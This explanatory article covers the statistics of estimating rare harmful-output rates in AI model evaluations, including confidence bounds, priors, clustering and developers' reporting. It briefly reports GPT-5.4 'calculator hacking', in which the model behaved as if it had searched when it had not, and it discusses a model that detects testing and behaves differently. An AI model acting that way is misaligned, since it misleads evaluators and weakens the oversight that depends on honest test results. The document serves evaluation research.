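# Estimating rare failure rates in model evaluation: many small samples or a few spot checks

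## What is being estimated, and the two ways to sample

Before a company releases an AI model, evaluators test how often it does something harmful, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon or encouraging a user who talks of suicide. They give the model a set of prompts, score the responses and count the failures. This works well enough for common failures, but one that occurs once in several thousand or several million responses will usually not appear in an ordinary test. The evaluator then has to decide how much a test with no failures shows about the failure rate, and how to use a limited number of trials to learn more. One approach spreads the trials thinly over all the situations the model might meet, and the other examines a few situations closely. The problem is older than AI, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with estimating the prevalence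 of a rare disease, the accident rate of commercial aircraft or the frequency of faults in mass production.

### Why a very small rate matters

Small failure rates matter when a model is used at high volume. Users of the consumer versions of ChatGPT sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The service has grown since, and by July 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Test sets are far smaller, typically hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

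If a failure happens once in 100,000 responses, a test of 500 prompts with one response each has about a 1 in 200 chance of showing it at all. At the volume of June 2025, the same rate would mean about 26,000 failures a day.

The average number of failures and the chance of at least one are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The average is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without any. The two figures are close only when both are small, so the paper's footnote equating them uses the approximation where it doesn't hold.

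### Population, trial unit and error

A failure rate is the share of trials in a stated population on which the model shows the harmful behaviour. The population is all the cases the claim covers, each counted as often as it occurs, such as all the messages a chatbot receives in a month or all requests for help with chemistry. The trial unit is what counts as one trial, which may be a response, a prompt, a conversation, an agent run (in which the model works through many steps with software tools) or an entire testing campaign.

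The choice of population matters a good deal, but evaluators often leave it vague. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response in each, and counted the misbehaviour. Their ChatGPT data exclude business customers, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the rates apply only to the remaining conversations. When the researchers replaced recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their predictions rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

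Even with the population fixed, the rate depends on more than the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists the other factors: the procedure for provoking the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who is misusing the system and how) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

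An estimate is the figure the evaluator computes from a sample to approximate the true rate. Its bias is the difference between the true rate and the average estimate the same procedure would give over many repetitions. Its variance measures how widely those estimates scatter around their average. Extra trials of the same kind reduce the variance but not the bias.

Williams and colleagues underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but measured 35.2 after release. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so simulating more conversations would have reduced the random variation in the estimate but probably not corrected the error.

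### Rates per response, per prompt and per user

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both harmless and harmful answers. Jones and colleagues use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a single response to a given prompt shows the behaviour. The failure rate per response is the average of these probabilities over the population of prompts, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. The failure rate per prompt is the share of prompts that count as failing, which depends on how the evaluator defines failure.

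Angell and colleagues measured how much the failure rate can depend on its definition. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public test set, StrongREJECT, without using tricks to get round the models' safeguards. When the models gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B (a small model from Meta) gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. They then drew 10,000 answers to each request with the normal randomness switched on, and 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on the first measure but 63.9% on the second.

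The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one bad answer in 10,000. That figure alone is compatible with a failure rate per response below 1 in 10,000, or with a far higher one.

The rate also depends on whether one counts messages or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, and 0.07% of users active in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are rates of user situations, not model failures, but the arithmetic is the same. Chatterji and colleagues give 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 each. If the flagged messages were spread independently across users, about 0.26% of users would send at least one in a week. The much lower estimate of 0.07% suggests that affected users send three or four such messages each on average, though this is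 rough because the two sources are a few months apart. The same calculation gives about five for signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot, which appear in 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users.

The right rate to estimate depends on the harm. An operator who wants to know how many bad answers to expect needs the rate per response. The rate per user is a better fit when a person suffers the harm only once, however many bad answers follow. For a catastrophic failure, the relevant measure may be what Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk, the probability that n queries, answered once each, produce the behaviour at least once. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can approach 1 even when every pᵢ is small.

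### Increments and spot checks

An increment is one small draw, often a single response, from one of many points spread across the whole population. A fixed rule selects these points, such as picking conversations at random from a log or taking every thousandth one. A spot check is a concentrated examination of one or a few points, which the evaluator picks by judgement, at random or on a schedule.

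This contrast combines three differences that can vary independently: breadth (3,000 situations or three), how the evaluator chooses the situations, and depth (the number of responses in each). The WildChat test by Williams and colleagues was wide, random and shallow, with one new response in each of 100,000 conversations. The StrongREJECT experiment was narrow and very deep, on requests that its designers had written to be harmful. An evaluator could also draw 30 situations at random and take 100 responses in each, which would be narrow and deep without relying on judgement to choose the situations.

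It helps to keep spread, depth and the choice of points separate because they affect an estimate differently. The choice of points determines bias, while spread and depth mostly affect variance. How much each of those two reduces variance depends on how strongly outcomes within one situation agree, which is the problem of clustering.

A random spot check gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but a single check can be far off. Suppose a model meets ten equally common situations and always fails in exactly one of them, so the true rate is 10%. An evaluator picks one situation at random and examines it thoroughly. The result is 0% nine times in ten and 100% one time in ten. The average over many such checks is 10%, but no single check gives a result near that. Examining the chosen situation more thoroughly would not bring the result any closer to the true rate.

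In a spot check, an experienced tester chooses prompts where trouble seems likely, and may quickly find failures that a random sample would miss for years. But the share of these prompts that fail can't be turned into a rate for the population, because nobody knows how much likelier they are to fail than ordinary ones. OpenAI selects examples for its mental health tests because they are likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The relative improvement between models need not carry over either. On one such test, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5. That is an 89% fall in failures, while OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in difficult real conversations.

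Williams and colleagues tested this more directly. They compared their uniform sample of conversations with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the uniform sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%, barely better than chance. To estimate a rate from the challenging prompts, the researchers had to fit a line relating past test scores to past rates in real use. The uniform sample did less well at predicting the size of the rates. It beat the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, but across all 20 categories it was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Random selection therefore removes one source of bias, an unknown skew in which prompts are chosen, but does not guarantee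 a good forecast.

### Four purposes of a test

Whether that tilt is a fault depends on what the test is for. It is intended when the goal is to find any failure at all. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) distinguishes measuring behaviour across a population of inputs from automated red teaming, which uses machines to search for inputs that make a model fail badly. The search needs only one such input, however unusual. According to Kaur, if the testing procedure has a probability ε of reporting a failure that is not real, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, or a hundredfold when ε is 1%. A clean result barely changes those odds, however many prompts the test contained.

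Estimating a failure rate requires a representative sample with enough failures to count. As failures become rarer, random samples soon contain too few. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. For such failures, OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing and other targeted analysis, which it describes as complementary to the simulations.

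Bounding a failure rate, rather than estimating it, means claiming only that the rate is no higher than some figure. A test with no failures can support such a claim. Evaluators usually use an upper confidence bound, a limit that is at or above the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, typically 95%. Many release decisions need only a bound. If a developer would accept any rate below 1 in 1,000, it matters little whether the true rate is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000.

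Taking many responses to each prompt is worthwhile when the goal is to explain a failure. An investigator who wants to know why a prompt fails has to hold most of it fixed, vary one thing at a time, and take enough responses to detect a change in the elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could shift this probability by several orders of magnitude, which one response to each of 3,000 unrelated prompts could not have shown.

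### The running example

We can compare the designs on equal terms using an invented case. A model meets 10,000 situations, all equally common. It fails half the time in 20 of them and never fails in the other 9,980. The failure rate per response is therefore 20/10,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 1,000. The evaluator doesn't know this rate or which 20 situations cause failures, and can collect up to 3,000 responses. When a design calls for random situations, the evaluator draws them with replacement, which means every draw picks from all 10,000 with equal chance and the same situation can come up twice. For now, the judge (the person, program or model that labels each output as a failure or not) makes no mistakes.

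The model fails on 1 in 1,000 responses, and 1 in 500 situations can produce a failure. The share of users who see a failure depends on how the situations are distributed among users. If each user meets 26 situations a week at random, about 2.6% of users see at least one failure. If each user instead repeats one situation 26 times, only 0.2% do, and they see about 13 failures each.

Angell and colleagues found that many prompts given to real models have a small but positive elicitation probability, whereas the example uses only one half and zero. This simplification keeps the arithmetic short, and all the failures still occur in a few situations, which causes most of the trouble. The evaluator could use the 3,000 responses for 3,000 separate draws, for 100 responses in each of 30 situations, or for a single situation that looks suspicious.

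## What independent trials can show about a rare failure

The simplest way to use the 3,000 responses in the running example is to make 3,000 separate random draws. Every trial then fails with the same probability, p = 1/1,000, and no outcome affects another. The number of failures in n such trials follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail.

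### Precision depends on the number of failures

Score each failure as 1 and each clean response as 0. One trial then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The estimated failure rate is the average score, k/n, and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

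For a rare failure, the standard error is more informative as a share of the failure rate p. Dividing the standard error by p gives √((1 − p)/(np)), which is very close to 1/√(np) when p is small. Precision therefore depends on np, the expected number of failures in n trials. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, or 100/p trials. That is about 100,000 trials at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and 100 million at a rate of 1 in a million. A 95% margin of plus or minus 10% requires about 384 expected failures.

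With 3,000 draws, the evaluator can expect three failures, with a relative error of 58%. About 5% of such tests show no failures, 15% show one, 22% show two, and another 22% show three.

The textbook 95% interval treats the estimate as normally distributed and extends 1.96 standard errors either side of it. The evaluator doesn't know p, so the formula uses k/n in its place, which makes the interval unreliable when there are few failures. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. With one failure in 3,000, the interval runs from below zero to 0.00099, which still excludes the true rate of 0.001. These two outcomes occur in about a fifth of tests, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time.

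*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found the same weakness in simulated evaluations (the CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation). Of the methods it compared, only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval kept their stated coverage in small samples. The Wilson interval tests each candidate failure rate using the standard error that rate would produce, so it still has width when no failures are observed. The paper's full title limits the warning to fewer than a few hundred datapoints, but when failures are rare the normal interval can fail with more, as it does here with 3,000.

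Bootstrapping, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the observed results, doesn't help either. If the sample contains no failures, every resample is clean too.

### Bounds from few or no failures

A better approach to a clean result is to ask which failure rates would make it surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

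upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Kaur traces its formal treatment to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on interpreting trials in which nothing went wrong.

The formula also gives the number of failure-free trials needed to bring the bound below a chosen rate. That number is 299 for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many trials.

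The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, extends this reasoning to any number of failures. If k failures are observed, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer would be just improbable enough to rule out, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would be just as improbable. A one-sided 95% bound puts the whole 5% error on one side, while a two-sided 95% interval splits it into 2.5% at each end. Each additional failure raises the upper bound, so more trials are needed to bring it down to a given target.

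| Failures seen | One-sided upper 95% bound, roughly | Bound from 3,000 trials | Trials needed for a bound below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1 in 1,002 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1 in 633 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1 in 477 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 1 in 387 | 7,752 |

The smallest test in the last column needs only 2,995 trials but allows no failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 responses, a tenth of the target rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in those trials and so missing the bound. If the evaluator plans for 7,752 trials and allows up to three failures, the same model passes 99% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the plan beforehand, because extending a test after seeing a failure changes the error rate.

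Even a typical result leaves a wide range. With three failures in 3,000 trials, the estimate equals the true rate, yet the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 1 in 4,850 to 1 in 340. The lower limit is especially weak for rare failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to model outputs and got a lower limit of zero whenever the sample contained no harmful output. Avoiding this would have taken a very large sample. An evaluator can still use a test with no failures to set an upper bound, but not to show that a problem exists.

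A single bound can still be wrong. In the running example, a clean test produces a bound of 1 in 1,002, slightly below the true rate of 1 in 1,000. The method fails only when the test is clean, which happens about 5% of the time. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, derive the same bound for false alarms by software that detects AI-written text, and explain its limits. The bound doesn't give the probability that the true rate lies below it or predict that the next batch will be clean. It also requires a sample size fixed in advance and independent trials, and prompts with a common origin may not be independent.

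These bounds can be loose in small tests of AI agents. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on administrative tasks, such as closing a support case, and counted the runs that did damage. Many tasks got only eight runs. When none of the eight did damage, the two-sided interval for the damage rate still extended to 36.9%, and the paper labels such tasks "no damage observed" rather than safe. On another task, the same model did damage in 4 of 16 runs, and an agent with a true rate of 25% would do no damage in eight runs one time in ten.

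*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports an upper bound of about 7% for 0 failures in 40 episodes and 2.60% for 0 in 140. These bounds are not directly comparable because the first is one-sided and the second is two-sided. The one-sided bound for 0 in 140 is 2.1%. The paper also reports that an episode with a leading model took 30 to 60 seconds and cost roughly $0.10 to $0.50. At those prices, the 2,995 episodes needed to bound a rate below 1 in 1,000 would cost about $300 to $1,500 per model, excluding any cost of checking the outputs by hand.

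### What a Bayesian prior adds

A Bayesian analysis can produce a bound that the failure rate has a 95% probability of lying below, which is how many readers interpret any 95% bound. This requires a further assumption, called a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. The evaluator then updates the prior with the results. A common choice of prior is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *k* failures and *n* − *k* clean trials, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. The prior therefore acts roughly like an earlier test with *a* failures and *b* clean trials.

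After 3,000 clean trials, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate depends heavily on the choice of prior. A uniform prior (a = b = 1), which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives a limit of about 1 in 1,000, almost identical to the Clopper–Pearson bound. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), another standard choice for someone who claims no special knowledge, gives 1 in 1,560. An evaluator who already trusts the model might choose a = 1 and b = 9,999, which has an average rate of 1 in 10,000. With that prior, the limit is already 1 in 3,340 before any trials, and the 3,000 clean trials lower it to 1 in 4,340.

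A more extreme prior gives even odds that the model never fails and spreads the rest of the probability uniformly. After 3,000 clean trials, the probability that it never fails rises to 99.97% and the upper limit drops to zero. This near-certainty would be wrong in the running example, but the clean trials could not reveal the error, because a model that fails very rarely would also be likely to pass them all.

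The choice of prior matters much less once the trials include more than a few failures. With 30 failures in 30,000 trials, the uniform prior gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 737, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 748.

The tighter Jeffreys limit can also be too low too often if the aim is a bound that holds in 95% of tests. Suppose the true rate is 7 in 10,000. A test of 3,000 trials will then show no failures 12% of the time, and whenever it does, the Jeffreys limit of 6.4 in 10,000 will be below the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound would still cover it. A prior is useful when it rests on real evidence, such as extensive tests of a closely related model, but the evaluator should then publish the prior along with the bound that uses only the new trials.

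### How far a clean result should shift belief

A bound gives the highest rate compatible with a result, but a decision-maker may also want to know how strongly the result favours one rate over another. Kaur calculates this in a single-author preprint from July 2026. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur notes, and the formulas are short enough for readers to recompute the figures.

A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent trials without a failure. The smallest test size in this table, 520, is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful prompts, and 2,100 is the size of the largest test set in Kaur's comparison.

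| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Seeing no failures in 520 independent trials would be strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

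Kaur measures the evidence by comparing an elevated failure rate with one half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one, and it multiplies the odds of the higher rate. For 520 clean trials and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, so the odds of the higher rate fall by less than a quarter. At these rates, one failure in 520 trials is stronger evidence than none, because its ratio of 1.54 raises the odds by about half.

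At higher rates the order reverses. When the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, Kaur finds that a clean run of 520 trials carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the lower rate, because 520 trials would average about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower.

The same thing happens in the running example. Against a rate of 1 in 2,000, a clean set of 3,000 cuts the odds of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 4.5. Each failure then roughly doubles them. One failure still leaves a factor of 2.2 in favour of the lower rate, two leave the odds almost unchanged, and only a third favours the higher rate. An evaluator who treats any failure as bad news about the rate would draw the wrong conclusion from a single one. (It would of course still prove that the model can fail.)

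Kaur then calculates how many clean trials each kind of claim requires:

| Claim | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate has under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

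The 5% row repeats the requirement for an upper bound below the stated rate. The shift needed depends on the stakes and on what the evaluator believed beforehand. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses began at even odds, the test has to shift the odds a hundredfold toward the lower rate. If the lower rate was instead already ten times as likely, a tenfold shift is enough.

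These requirements are fairly demanding because the alternative is a rate half as high. Shifting the odds tenfold against a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,602 clean trials when the alternative is 1 in 2,000, but about 2,560 when it is 1 in 10,000. The minimum is about 2,300, when the alternative is a rate of zero.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 requires about 3,680 prompts for each model, whereas bounding a single model's rate below 1 in 100 requires 299 prompts with no failures.

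### Can a benchmark ever certify the rarest categories?

Kaur's strongest claim is that below a certain failure rate, no passive benchmark of feasible size can provide useful evidence of safety. A passive benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts, unlike testing that adapts to the model's answers. With at most 100,000 trials, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. For any failure rate below this, even a perfect score shifts the odds between that rate and one half as high by less than a factor of two.

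The algebra is right, but the ceiling of 100,000 trials is a choice. At the agent prices above, 100,000 episodes would cost $10,000 to $50,000, and a large developer could pay for ten times as many. Single responses usually cost less, and Williams and colleagues have already simulated one in each of 100,000 conversations. A ceiling of a million trials would move the boundary to 1.4 in a million, but the cost would still rise as the target rate fell. Bounding a rate below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million clean trials, or $3 million to $15 million at those prices for one model and one claim. The argument against ever larger benchmarks therefore holds for extremely rare failures, but it doesn't establish a fixed rate below which such benchmarks are infeasible.

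The claim also assumes that trials are approximately independent. Benchmarks often include many prompts built from one template, and these tend to succeed or fail together. This makes a result with no failures more likely at any given failure rate. The design effect measures the resulting loss of information. In the running example, 100 responses in each of 30 random situations would show no failures 94% of the time, compared with 5% for 3,000 separate draws. Clustering therefore strengthens Kaur's negative claim, because the real limit is even less favourable than the calculated one.

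Kaur argues that AdvBench, with its 520 prompts, could support a tenfold shift for a harm that occurs once in 100 responses, which requires 458 independent trials. This argument is weaker if the prompts come from a much smaller number of families, because they may then provide less evidence than 458 independent trials. The prompts would also have to represent the population named in the claim. Kaur accepts that a benchmark run with no failures places no bound on failures in live use without an assumption linking the test prompts to that use.

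If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, the trials are dependent in a more serious way, because the same change in behaviour affects all of them. Running more prompts would measure the model's behaviour under test more precisely but reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere.

Testers can reduce the number of trials they need in two ways. They can use a stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers, which makes the recorded event more common, but the result then applies to that broader event. They can also use a procedure that better separates safe from unsafe models. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would shift the odds ninefold towards safety, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would if unsafe models failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on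 1 in 2,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would give less evidence of safety than one does in the first case.

These success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. The evaluator has to estimate how often the procedure succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous capability and how often it succeeds against an acceptable model. An expert's hundred probes within one campaign count as one trial, because each probe depends on the answers to earlier ones. Even a campaign with well-measured success rates doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary use.

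### What developers publish

A reader needs the number of failures, the number of trials and the trial unit to recompute any of these bounds. Kaur shows how much the unit matters with Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a two-sided interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, that number could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses.

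Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each harm category. Besides the counts and the unit, it asks for:

- the method of provoking the behaviour, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between related trials
- an exact Clopper–Pearson bound on the actual counts, with a separate bound that allows for clustering
- the smallest difference the test could detect, and its chance of detecting it
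- the evidence threshold, the likelihood ratio achieved and the claim it supports
- the procedure's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models
- the distance between test prompts and live use, and results on reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks.

The paper's claim that laboratories already hold all the data these fields require is plausible for the counts but not for the whole list. Kaur says elsewhere that the success rate against acceptable models is difficult to estimate and that no large public collection of real adversarial traffic exists, so at least outside evaluators would need new measurements. Readers would need only the counts, the unit and the way the evaluator chose the prompts to calculate a basic bound and judge which population it covers.

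In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, dated 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents described the dependence between trials.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found that reporting on chemical and biological capability tests was more mixed. They chose reports that were already among the most detailed, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with a reporting standard called STREAM. The standard's criteria include the number of test items, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. At least one report met 16 of the 23 applicable criteria at least partly, but the reporting on individual tests was usually much worse. All three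 reports included results from versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. These tests measure what a model can do rather than how often it causes harm.

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for zero or near-zero results from eight developers in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Three of the selected results, all from capability tests, came with counts. OpenAI reported 0 successes in 10 attempts at one task, Anthropic 0 of 4 tasks solved, and Google DeepMind 0 of 13 hacking challenges. Four others, from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, had no denominator, and Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral. Singh deliberately selected results of this kind, so the audit can't show how common leaving out the denominator is, and the same developers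 may give full counts elsewhere.

The bound implied by Anthropic's zero successes again depends on whether tasks or attempts are counted. Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, and the model solved none of the four tasks. If those tasks were a random sample from a larger set, the upper 95% bound on the share of tasks the model can solve would be 53%. If the 120 attempts were independent, the upper 95% bound on the average success rate per attempt on those four tasks would be 2.5%.

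Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini but didn't give the number of trials or failures. It also didn't state a rounding rule, so readers can't tell whether there were any failures. If the rate was rounded to the nearest whole percentage, 14 failures in 3,000 responses would also appear as 0%.

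## Clustered failures and effective sample size

The bounds in the previous section assume that trials are independent, but trials in language model tests often are not. A model that has given usable weapon instructions in response to one prompt is much more likely to do so again for the same prompt than for an unrelated one. A group of trials whose outcomes tend to agree in this way is called a cluster.

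Clusters have several causes besides a repeated prompt. Prompts written from one template share the wording that does or doesn't get past a model's safeguards, and prompts on one topic may all run into the same gap in its training. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) groups agent tasks by scenario, and the tasks in each scenario share a set of tools and a starting state. One misleading tool description could therefore make every task in a scenario fail. Agents that work together in a single run also react to one another. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) put eight agents in every run, and its main tests count each run, rather than each agent, as one trial.

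A trial can belong to several clusters at once. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how harmful text in a prompt can make a model misbehave, lists four things that link its responses: the question, the family of similar questions, the template and the particular harmful text.

### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strongly outcomes within a cluster agree. When each response either passes or fails, ρ is the chance that a second response from the same cluster fails if the first one failed, minus the chance that it fails if the first one passed. It is 0 when the first response doesn't help predict the second, and 1 when the responses in each cluster either all fail or all pass.

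If the first of two responses to one random situation in the running example fails, the situation must be one of the 20 faulty ones, so the second fails with probability 1/2. If the first doesn't fail, the situation is almost certainly sound, and the second fails with probability about 1/2,000. The difference between these probabilities, ρ, is 0.4995, or about 0.5.

Now suppose the evaluator picks b clusters at random and takes m responses in each, so that n = bm. Each response has variance p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A cluster has m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). The number of failures in one cluster therefore has variance

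m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The clusters are independent of one another, so the variances of all b clusters add up. Dividing the number of failures by n gives the estimated failure rate, and divides the variance by n²:

variance of the estimate = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for n independent trials. The bracket is the design effect, and n divided by the design effect is the effective sample size. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, takes the formula from Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for m when clusters differ in size. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In an example from Kaur, 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1 give a design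 effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

As m grows, the effective sample size of a single cluster approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, responses to one situation never provide more information than two independent responses, however many are collected. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar limit for models used as judges. When a model rated the same item ten times, its errors had a ρ between 0.50 and 0.93 on the main test set, so the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

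### Thirty situations or 3,000

The evaluator in the running example can run a wide test, which samples one response in each of 3,000 random situations, or a deep test, which samples 100 responses in each of 30.

| | Wide test: 3,000 × 1 | Deep test: 30 × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of seeing no failure | 5% | 94% |
| Design effect | 1 | about 50 |
| Effective sample size | 3,000 | about 60 |
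| Standard error (true rate 0.1%) | 0.06 percentage points | 0.41 percentage points |

The deep test produces no failures unless it includes one of the 20 faulty situations. Each random pick misses them with probability 0.998, so all 30 picks miss with probability 0.998^30, or 94%. In nearly all the remaining cases, the test includes exactly one faulty situation, which produces about 50 failures and an estimate of 1.7%, about 17 times the true rate.

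A deep test that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence about the population. If a share q of all situations were faulty, the chance that 30 sampled situations would include none of them would be (1 − q)^30, which falls to 5% when q is 9.5%. The result is therefore compatible with 950 faulty situations, although the example has only 20. If each of those 950 failed half the time, nearly 5% of all responses would be failures. But an evaluator who applied the rule of three to the 3,000 responses would report an upper bound of 0.1%.

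The deep test does provide substantial information about the 30 situations it covered. Because it found no failures in 100 responses to each, the upper 95% bound on the elicitation probability in any one of them is 3%.

The two tests are equally good when failures are spread evenly. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each response, in each of the 10,000 situations. One failure then doesn't make another in the same situation more likely, so ρ is 0 and the design effect is 1. Both tests have a 5% chance of showing no failures, and the rule of three holds for both.

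In an intermediate case, 200 situations might each fail 5% of the time. The failure rate is again 1 in 1,000, but ρ is about 0.05, the design effect of the deep test is about 6, and the chance that it shows no failures is 55%. At the same failure rate, the deep test therefore has a 5%, 55% or 94% chance of showing no failures, depending on how far the failures concentrate in a few inputs. The evaluator usually doesn't know this beforehand.

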